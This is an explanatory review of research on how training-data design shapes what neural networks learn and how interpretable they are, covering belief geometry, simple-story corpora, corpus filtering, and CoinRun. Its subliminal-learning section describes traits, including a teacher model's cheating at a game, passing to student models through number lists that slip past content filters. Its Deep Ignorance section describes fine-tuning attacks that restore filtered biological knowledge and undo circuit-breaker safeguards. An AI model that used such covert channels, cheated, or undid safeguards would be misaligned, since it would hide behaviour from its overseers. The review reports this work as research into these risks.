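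The Mess3 result is less surprising than it looks, because the belief and the probabilities of the next token determine each other. Any network that predicts the next token well must therefore carry information equivalent to the belief. A second process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then their xor, is a better test. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. A network that kept only what it needed to predict the next bit would represent those beliefs identically. But distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31), so the network had also kept information that is useful only for predicting later bits.

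However, Shai and colleagues didn't find this geometry in any single layer, only in the combined activations of all the layers. Their regression is also a probe, so it doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs, and they say they did not test whether the network computes the updates. They mention a hand-built transformer that solves the xor task without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require the linear arrangement they found.

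A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), examines the middle of the network. An exact belief update multiplies by one table after another, but attention can only add separate contributions from earlier tokens. The paper derives the beliefs that this restriction would produce. Each earlier token contributes the change it would have caused by itself, adjusted for the number of steps since. Over a central range of the settings studied, the geometry of these beliefs closely matches the network's intermediate activations. Predicting these activations therefore required knowing the architecture as well as the data.

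In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A belief about the combined state would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. Larger networks, with enough room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. The researchers found the directions belonging to each process by varying that process while holding the other four fixed. The directions for different processes were roughly perpendicular.

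They then replaced some tokens with random ones. A predictor can't distinguish the genuine tokens from the random ones, and this uncertainty links its beliefs about the five processes, so separate beliefs are no longer fully accurate. Even so, the networks used about ten dimensions at first, and with heavy noise they later used more. This suggests that training favours separate representations, at least early on, even when these are somewhat less accurate.

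Removing information from the data can make the ideal representation more complicated. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes two interacting agents that each emit a symbol at every step. An observer who receives both symbols can track the agents separately, and 8 dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variance in the observer's beliefs about them. If either agent's symbols are hidden, the observer has to infer them, which makes the beliefs about the two agents depend on each other, and the number of dimensions rises to 22. A developer who filters out a variable that still influences the rest of the data could cause the same problem.

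### Stories in simple words

Nobody can write down the process that generates ordinary English, but a researcher can restrict the vocabulary and subject matter. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short stories in words that three- and four-year-olds usually understand. Without further constraints, the models would have written very similar stories, so Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from this list. They also assigned random features, such as dialogue or a bad ending.

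Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories from this dataset, as did a model with a single transformer layer. Models of about 125 million parameters trained on broad collections of text can rarely keep a story coherent.

Eldan and Li present "preliminary evidence" that the small models are also easier to interpret. In the single-layer model, some attention heads (units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) attended to tokens a fixed distance back. Others linked words to the story's characters or to important objects, such as a banana. In a model with 1 million parameters, one neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence and another to verbs describing an action. Eldan and Li found no apparent role for either of the two neurons they examined in GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on much broader text.

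This comparison changes both the model's size and its training data, so it can't show which made the neurons easier to interpret. The researchers also looked for the neurons' roles using only 20 children's stories. A GPT2-XL neuron that responds to legal language or computer code would seem meaningless on those stories, even if its role were clear on other text.

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found TinyStories too formulaic, with "once upon a time" appearing in 59 per cent of its stories, so they made a successor, described in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*. They specified a theme, topic, style and narrative feature for each story, and often the first letter and part of speech of its opening word. The most common four-word phrase in the new dataset, "took a deep breath", appeared in only 7.5 per cent of stories.

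These specifications also serve as labels, but they are much less reliable than the states of a hidden Markov model. When another language model tried to identify the labels from the stories, it got the topic right 49 per cent of the time and the style 14.5 per cent. Some labels may be hard to recognise, and the generating model may not always have followed its instructions.

Finke and colleagues removed the difference in size by comparing two single-layer models of about 8 million parameters each, one trained on TinyStories and the other on SimpleStories. They chose a design whose weights can be converted into a table of how strongly each token promotes each possible next token, ignoring attention. In the TinyStories model, the largest entry linked the start of a story to "once", and between 6 and 10 per cent of the unusually large entries involved stray characters left by encoding errors.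 In the SimpleStories model, most of the largest entries joined parts of a word, such as "anx" and "iety".

This is good evidence that the weights encode repetition and errors in the data, but weaker evidence that the SimpleStories model is easier to interpret, since a weight that links "once" to "upon" is about as easy to explain as a weight can be. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good substitute for researchers' subjective judgement of how easy a model is to work with.

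Neither paper compares a model trained on restricted stories with one of the same size and design trained on ordinary text. The best-supported benefit of restricting the language is indirect. It allows a very small model to write coherently, and a small model has fewer parts to examine. However, such a model may also contain fewer mechanisms worth finding. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which uses TinyStories to test a more interpretable design, says that highly intricate circuits are unlikely to develop in models trained on such simple text.

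### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network that predicts accurately may not have learned the process that generated its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary orbits. They simulated planets orbiting a sun under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

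Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Vafa and colleagues call these variables the state, and reasoned that a network organised around the state should rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples. They continued training the network on 100 small datasets in which the correct output was a simple function of the state, then examined its predictions for other inputs. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and its answers often differed between orbits whose states were similar.

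They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The network had learned from simulations based on this law, but its force predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers then retrained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true state as its input recovered Newton's law in every sample.

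The model may have failed partly because it lacked information about the planet's mass, m₁. The force is proportional to m₁, but a planet's mass has very little effect on its own orbit, and the simulations left out the pull of the planets on one another, so the positions carried little information about m₁. The comparison model received the masses directly. The missing information can't explain the poor force directions, however, because these depend only on where the planet and the sun are.

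Prediction also doesn't require the Newtonian description. Someone who knows an ellipse's size, shape and orientation, the planet's position on it and the orbital period can predict the orbit without calculating a force, as Kepler did before Newton. Similarly, Shai and colleagues (2024) point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences. They expect networks to learn a minimal version, which need not be the one the experimenter wrote. The orbit network may have learned a good description of ellipses that is a poor starting point for learning forces. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it relies on piecemeal rules, but they inferred this from how it learned new tasks, not from examining its internal computation.

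Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data by building his laws of motion into a network's architecture.

The board game Othello gave a similar result. Networks trained on lists of moves predicted a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. In tests on new tasks, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same moves.

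This seems to conflict with the xor experiment, in which a network kept apart beliefs that led to the same immediate prediction. The size of the problem may explain the difference, since the xor process has 36 beliefs while Othello has an enormous number of boards. Shai and colleagues also tested whether the activations contained the information, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relied on it when learning something new, so both results could hold for the same network.

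### From artificial to natural data

The circular arrangement found in modular addition also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. Shai and colleagues' 2024 paper cites research that found large language models representing the days of the week in a circle. Their 2026 paper cites Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (2025), which reports a similar method of calculation. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. The method therefore isn't limited to small transformers that receive numbers as symbols.

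There is less reason to expect circles where the subject isn't cyclical. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the Fourier transforms in Nanda and colleagues' explanation are specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single task, whereas larger models contain many circuits for much harder tasks.

Belief geometry is harder to test in natural language because nobody knows the hidden states. Shai and colleagues' 2024 experiments used processes with three to five states and two or three tokens, while modern language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They expect exact beliefs about natural language to need more dimensions than a layer has. A model would then have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict how. In their 2026 paper, they argue that this shortage of dimensions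 strongly favors representing separate parts of the world separately in large models, but they call the extension to larger models only "plausible". Their noisy-token experiment is a reason for caution, since the parts of a natural text are rarely independent.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for such structures directly in large language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method groups these features and looks for groups whose activations form a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. The paper first tests the method on a small model whose belief geometry was known. In the large models, it reports promising evidence for two groups, but calls the findings preliminary and leaves open whether language models represent abstract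 variables, such as the mode of discourse, in this way.

Artificial tasks are useful for checking methods of this kind even if the structures don't carry over. If a tool misses a triangle in a small network that is known to contain one, a researcher has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a large model. Shai and colleagues have used their results to question an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that a network with enough dimensions would give every concept its own perpendicular direction. In their networks, the activations for different contexts weren't perpendicular even when there were more than enough dimensions, because the angles between them reflected how similar the predictions were.

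## Filtering text, and what the filter misses

Researchers can delete part of a body of ordinary English text, though they can't choose the process that produced it. Linguists do this to find out what evidence a language model learns grammar from. They choose a construction, delete every sentence that shows it, train a new model on the rest and test whether that model accepts the construction. The deleted sentences are direct evidence that the construction is grammatical. If the new model still accepts it, the remaining sentences must contain indirect evidence, from which a learner can infer that it is grammatical.

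### Deleting a construction from the corpus

Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training*, filtered text from the English Wikipedia for 15 grammatical phenomena. They tested models on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which built on this study, reports that deleting all the direct evidence for a phenomenon generally had modest effects. Patil and colleagues inferred that indirect evidence must exist, but they couldn't identify it with their design. Some of their filters were also narrow. The one for passives removed only passive sentences that used words from the test, so models still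 saw other passives and were tested only on whether they extended the passive to new words.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, looked for indirect evidence from which language models could learn one rare construction, as in "a beautiful five days". The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. They found the construction in 2,448 of the 11.5 million utterances, or 0.02 per cent, in a corpus of about 100 million words. They trained small transformers on the full corpus and on a version without those utterances, repeating other text to keep the total length the same.

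Each test compared a correct phrase with four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The model had to score the correct phrase above all four, after a correction for length and word frequency. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, and models trained without the construction succeeded 47 per cent of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, treating the four comparisons as independent coin flips. If all five scores were random, the correct phrase would come first 20 per cent of the time, which is still well below 47 per cent.

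The filter could have missed some examples, since it found 17 out of 18 in a final check by hand. To see whether missed examples could explain the result, the researchers replaced 300 of the real phrases with scrambled ones and tested the models on the scrambled order. The results barely changed, so a few hundred missed examples probably weren't responsible. They also trained models on a corpus in which every instance of the construction had the order "five beautiful a days". These models scored only 37 per cent on that order, which is worse than other models scored on the real construction without seeing any examples of it.

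Misra and Mahowald then deleted other material along with the construction:

| Also deleted | Example | Utterances | Further fall in the correct phrase's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other determiners with an adjective, number and plural noun | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar | "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large |
| The same, plus quantities treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large |
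| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | Large |
| Random text | | 571,874 | Small |

Deleting phrases that treat a quantity as singular, as in "a few days is all we need", made the unseen construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. The researchers inferred that models learn the rare construction partly by generalising from these more common phrases. The effect of balancing adjectives and numbers is harder to interpret, because balancing also strongly affected a model that only counts sequences of up to four words. Part of the effect may therefore come from a simple preference for adjectives after "a".

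### Searching for indirect evidence without a hypothesis

This method requires someone to guess which constructions might help. Dai and colleagues instead ranked every sentence in the corpus with influence functions, which estimate how leaving out one training sentence would change a model, without retraining it. The estimate is

f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ) ≈ (1/N) qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ,

where f is a smooth measure of the model's errors on the grammar tests, θ is its weights after training on all N sentences, and θ₋ᵢ is its weights after training without sentence i. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of the training loss on that sentence, q is the gradient of f, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without H, the formula would be a dot product. It is positive when a training step on the sentence would also reduce errors on the grammar tests.

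For each of Patil and colleagues' 15 phenomena, Dai and colleagues set aside the direct evidence, deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), retrained the model and tested it on new pairs. As a control, they deleted random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting the random ones for every phenomenon and from each of five starting points. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4.

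The influential sentences for each phenomenon were also fairly specific to it. Deleting them lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on other phenomena by only 0.3. They met at least some of the structural conditions in the phenomenon's filter a median of 4.7 times as often as random sentences did. Deleting the sentences whose words best matched the tests lowered accuracy less, so shared vocabulary explained much less of the effect.

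Some of the largest falls in accuracy are hard to interpret because they occurred where the original models had hardly learned the rule. On one type of question, the models were right only 31 per cent of the time before any deletion, which is worse than guessing. Models also don't always make good use of indirect evidence. According to Dai and colleagues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba and colleagues, 2024) found only weak generalisation.

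### Tracing an ability to data and explaining its computation

These experiments show which data an ability depends on, but not how the network computes its answer. A model might accept "a beautiful five days" because it represents "five days" as a single quantity, or because it represents "five" as similar to "few" and reuses what it learned from "a few days". Deleting "a few days" from the corpus would harm the model in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to examine the model's activations and intervene on them.

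As with data planing, a result for a retrained network needn't hold for the original one. The score of 47 per cent doesn't show that the model that scored 70 per cent made little use of its 2,448 examples. When Misra and Mahowald left those examples in and deleted only the related constructions, scores fell much less. The importance of one kind of sentence to an ability therefore depends on what else is in the corpus. If either of two constructions is enough to teach a rule, deleting only one of them will change nothing, and a researcher who tests each this way could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

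### Inferring a fact that the filter removed

Indirect evidence is a problem for a developer who wants a variable to be absent. A filter that removes every statement of a fact may still leave hints from which a model can infer it, much as reweighting can leave a proxy in the data.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving a city a meaningless name, such as "City 50337", and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the city's distances and directions from known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no document included this fact. One distance places a city on a circle, two distances usually leave two possible points, and a third picks out one of them. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would identify the city, and added noise to the distances. They trained each model on about 5,000 examples for each of five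 hidden cities.

The models then answered questions about the country, the city and its food more accurately than a baseline that used the same answers with the wrong city names. Their prompts contained no training examples, and they could not reason in writing. A model without this training essentially failed, even with up to 200 examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the locations during training and stored them in their weights.

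In another task, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. In a third, a model trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could write down the function's definition. Performance was unreliable, and the model failed on some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the researchers compared them, so more capable models may be better at inferring information that was filtered out.

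This is good evidence that deleting explicit statements isn't always enough. But the experiment made the inference easier than it would be in a filtered corpus. The hints filled the fine-tuning data, whereas hints in a filtered corpus would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. GPT-3.5 also already knew about Paris, so it only had to link a new name to a familiar place. Learning a scientific fact that appears nowhere in the corpus could be much harder.

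### Traits carried by unrelated data

Sometimes a person could find no hint in the remaining data of what a model will learn from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student may then answer "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

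Cloud and colleagues explained this by the student and teacher starting from the same model. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and let J describe how the model's outputs on the unrelated data respond to small changes in its weights. On that data, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference changes the student's weights by

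ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The dot product of this change with Δ is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. So unless the teacher's outputs on the data are unchanged, the student's first step takes it partly towards the teacher's weights, whatever the data is about.

Suppose a teacher and a student model each have two weights, a and b, that start at 0. In both models, the score for the answer "cat" is a, and the output on number lists is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its a to 1, which also raises its output on number lists to 1. When the student is trained to match that output, gradient descent raises both of its weights to 0.5, so its score for "cat" rises to half the teacher's. If the student's output on number lists were b − a instead, matching the teacher's output would lower the student's a to −0.5, reversing the preference.

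*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the clearest demonstration, in which a teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits. The teacher also had extra "ghost" outputs that played no part in its training, but they still changed because training altered the earlier layers they shared with the digit outputs. A student network then learned to copy only the ghost outputs, on synthetic inputs such as random noise. It acquired the teacher's ability to classify digits without receiving a digit, a label or the teacher's classifications.

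The proof covers only a small step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't guarantee later steps will keep moving in the teacher's direction, especially if the teacher has moved a long way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence that, in the digit experiment, the alignment lasts over many steps and contributes to the transfer.

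*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the effect in language models to a single direction in the activations. The researchers measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's average activations, and how fine-tuning on numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along its own direction to their original values, more than half of the preference disappeared. The researchers had to intervene on both models to find this mechanism, because reading the number lists could not have revealed it.

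Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer doesn't work between different models, because the same concept has a different direction in each. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that student and teacher must share their initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that this is too strict. They varied separately the random weights from which pretraining began and the order of the pretraining data. For one family of small models, called Pythia, they compared students with controls that had learned from numbers written by an unbiased model:

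| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer, measured as the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal, was statistically clear but usually tiny when the two did not share a model. The strongest of these cases often needed long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. In a second model family, OLMo, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student shared the same pretrained model, 2.1 when they shared only the initial weights, and 3.4 when they shared only the pretraining text, so the main advantage came from sharing the pretrained model.

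Part of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then made new lists by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, and earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. A filter that checks each list for mentions of animals would pass all of this data, because the signal lies in the frequencies across thousands of lists.

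It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of all the weights. In one case, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent before training, but this fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights, although Tang and colleagues obtained it that way in a small Pythia model. The effect isn't confined to favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a game tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of episodes.

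Subliminal learning matters for data design mainly when another model wrote the training data, as with the restricted story corpora. Even then, the transfer would probably be weak if the new network is trained from scratch, because it doesn't start from the same pretrained model as the network that wrote the data.

### Keeping knowledge out of a larger model

The best evidence that filtering can work comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They wanted a model without specialised biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, and they tested for this knowledge with questions on related but relatively harmless topics. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and others on filtered versions.

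Their filter began with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. The strictest version deleted every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a second model to check the flagged documents in the final stage, and removed 4.96 per cent there. The researchers deliberately deleted too much rather than too little.

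It was hard to measure what the models didn't know because the multiple-choice test contained a shortcut. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test in which the model scores each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on this test. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline.

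The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the relevant papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's activations on unwanted topics, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Those articles had no such effect on the filtered models. If the knowledge had been present but suppressed, it should have returned quickly, so this is fairly strong evidence that the filtered models had never learned most of it.

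This result is compatible with the one in which a model inferred hidden cities. The strict filter removed so much surrounding biology that it probably removed many of the hints too, and the tests required precise facts. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable model might infer more from what remained. Filtering did not remove the models' ability to use the information. When the researchers put a paper's abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well.

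Filtering may also work better for removing knowledge than for removing general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other studies in which removing toxic text did not make models more robust to certain attacks, and sometimes made them less robust. They suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the corpus, whereas a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text. They base this hypothesis on a comparison of studies and did not test it with a single model and filter.

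O'Brien and colleagues' tests also do not show how a network that never learned a fact differs internally from one that learned it and then had it suppressed. They note that few researchers have studied this, and they released both their filtered and unfiltered models so that others can compare them.

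## When narrow data helps interpretation and when it hurts

Removing variables from the training data gives a network less to represent. But it may also leave so little variety that the network can fit the data by memorising details no person would think to look for. Experiments on a video game and on a small language model suggest that narrow data can make a network harder to interpret. Other experiments, on fine-tuned language models, suggest that narrow data can make it unusually easy to tell from the network what the data was about.

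### A game with more or fewer levels

CoinRun is a game in which a character runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program builds each level at random from the same set of walls, boxes and hazards. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network to play it. The network chooses the character's moves and estimates how likely the character is to reach the coin. The researchers worked out which activations in the third convolutional layer raised or lowered this estimate, and grouped them into a few features, many of which corresponded to objects such as coins, saws and enemies.

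The researchers tested two features by editing the network's weights. Removing the feature for saws increased failures caused by saws from 0.4 to 12.8 per cent of levels but hardly changed failures caused by enemies, so the network did use the feature. However, the original network hit saws in 32 per cent of levels when the researchers made them invisible, so the edited network must have had another way of detecting them.

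The researchers could find interpretable features only when they trained on many game levels, so they proposed what they call the diversity hypothesis. According to this, a network will generally develop features that people can interpret if, and only if, its training examples vary enough at the same level of abstraction as those features. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws each object from a handful of pictures. Consistent with the hypothesis, they found interpretable features for objects, but the features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised patterns of coloured pixels.

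Their reasoning for the "only if" part is that people can interpret only fairly general features, and training does not favour general features when memorised details fit the data just as well. They are less confident in the "if" part, because a feature must also be useful for the task. For example, a network won't learn to detect clouds just because the clouds vary.

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged whether each feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. The table gives averages over two networks and both researchers:

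| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99 per cent of its training levels. The network trained on only 100 levels gave an estimate that rose smoothly as the character advanced, which suggests it had memorised how long each level took. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

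The judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. Nobody told them how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly its estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They describe the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven. But the ratings for 1,000 levels (10 to 21 per cent) are far below those for 100,000 (70 to 96 per cent), so ordinary disagreement between the two researchers doesn't explain the rise.

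A bigger problem is that the ratings partly measure whether a network uses the variables a person would expect, which is different from whether a person can explain the network. The researchers marked a feature down if background objects affected the estimate, because such objects should not matter. But a network that recognises a particular crate and has memorised its distance from the coin is using a shortcut that a person can understand. In fact, the researchers had a fair idea of what the network trained on 100 levels was doing.

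Adding variety to the training data does not always help. In a separate attempt to understand the network, the researchers generated pictures that would strongly activate a feature, but got only shapeless clouds of colour. They retrained the network with randomly generated drawings of the objects, and also with noise added to the pictures, but the generated pictures did not improve. They suggest that the network could still play the game by detecting small patterns of pixels. If so, adding variety helps only when it stops simple cues from working.

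### Rules that apply to any token

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used an intervention instead of subjective ratings. They trained transformers to complete patterns. After "cup tree tree, lamp fish", the correct answer is "fish", because the example has the pattern ABB. After "cup tree cup, lamp fish", it is "lamp", because the pattern is ABA. These words are illustrative; the actual tokens were arbitrary.

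A network could solve this by representing the roles A and B separately from the tokens that fill them, which Li and Webb call a symbolic mechanism. In a network trained on varied data, they found three attention heads that linked the third token of the example to the earlier token that matched it. These heads' outputs depended on the pattern and hardly at all on which tokens made it up.

To measure this across many networks, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts, then subtracted the ABA average from the ABB average. They added this difference to the activations for a new ABA prompt, or subtracted it for a new ABB prompt. The flip rate is how often the network then gave the answer that fits the other pattern. Because the new prompts used different tokens, a high flip rate means that the network encodes the pattern in much the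 same way for all tokens and uses that encoding.

They varied the diversity of the data in four ways:

| What varied | Least diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200 | About 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | All | About 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Nearly 100% |
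| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks trained on 200 prompts memorised them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rate only confirms that they had not learned the task. The results for fixed roles and small vocabularies are more informative because those networks did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on, and you could not tell from their accuracy that they worked differently. The comparison of two patterns with ten is confounded by length, since the ten patterns were also longer.

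When every token has a fixed role, the network can identify the pattern from the third token alone. If "tree" only appears as B, a third token of "tree" means ABB. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that "tree" appeared only as A. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed this test, but networks with a large vocabulary passed it, even if every token had had a fixed role in training. The shortcut was equally reliable in both cases. The networks probably differed because the shortcut requires memorising a role for every token, which is much harder for 10,000 tokens than for 100, while the rule is equally hard to learn with any vocabulary. If so, a developer who can't remove a correlation may be able to make it too hard for the network to learn.

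Li and Webb measured most of these flip rates when the network first became accurate. With a vocabulary of 50, a network of 86 million parameters eventually developed the symbolic mechanism, but this took about 6.5 times as long as becoming accurate. A network with half a million parameters already had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it became accurate. Li and Webb think it was too small to learn the statistical solution that the larger network found first. Narrow data may therefore be less of a problem for interpreting small networks, although here the small network took longer to learn the task.

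The diversity of the training data mattered more than the architecture. Networks with altered attention had flip rates of 90 to 100 per cent, and so did a plain network without attention. A high flip rate shows that a network contains a reusable representation of the pattern, but it doesn't explain the rest of the computation, and Li and Webb say that how the plain network implements the mechanism is still an open question. Their result therefore need not conflict with the splicing experiment, in which Liao and colleagues could explain their networks' predictions only after changing the architecture. Li and Webb also found only part of the machinery that earlier research had identified in large language models, so their results may not predict how such models learn rules.

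### Few variables or few examples

A training set can be narrow because few variables change or because it contains few examples. A set of 100,000 grey circles that differ only in position and size is narrow in the first way, and a set of 100 CoinRun levels, in which many variables change, is narrow in the second. Both sets would produce activations with a low measured dimension, the circles because the activations depend on few numbers and the CoinRun levels because there are few examples.

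Few examples also create shortcuts by chance. Suppose a developer has four pictures of circles and four of squares, and each picture also has some irrelevant yes-or-no properties that occur at random, such as a speck in one corner. The chance that a given property perfectly separates the circles from the squares is 2 × (½)⁸, or 1 in 128. With more properties or more pictures, the chance that at least one property does so is:

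| Irrelevant properties | 8 pictures | 20 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 54% | 0.02% |

Removing irrelevant variables and adding examples both reduce the number of accidental shortcuts, so discarding examples to remove a variable can undo part of the benefit.

With very few examples, a network may not represent the variables at all. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks to compress inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The inputs had 10,000 possible features, of which about ten were present at a time. When the training set was small, the network stored the examples themselves. Their activations formed a regular polygon, while the directions for the features looked disordered. When the training set was large, the directions for five of the features formed a pentagon, and the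 network largely ignored the rest.

Between these extremes, neither result followed a steady trend as data was added. For a while, more data made the network worse at reconstructing new inputs, so an interpretability researcher who adds examples to a very small dataset may find that the network gets harder to explain before it gets easier. The CoinRun ratings also dipped after 100 levels, but only because of the single rating of 52.5 per cent.

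Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated these results and asked what determines when the switch to features happens. In networks with two hidden numbers, it happened once the training set contained each feature about ten times, whether the features were common or rare. The pattern was less clear in networks with more hidden numbers.

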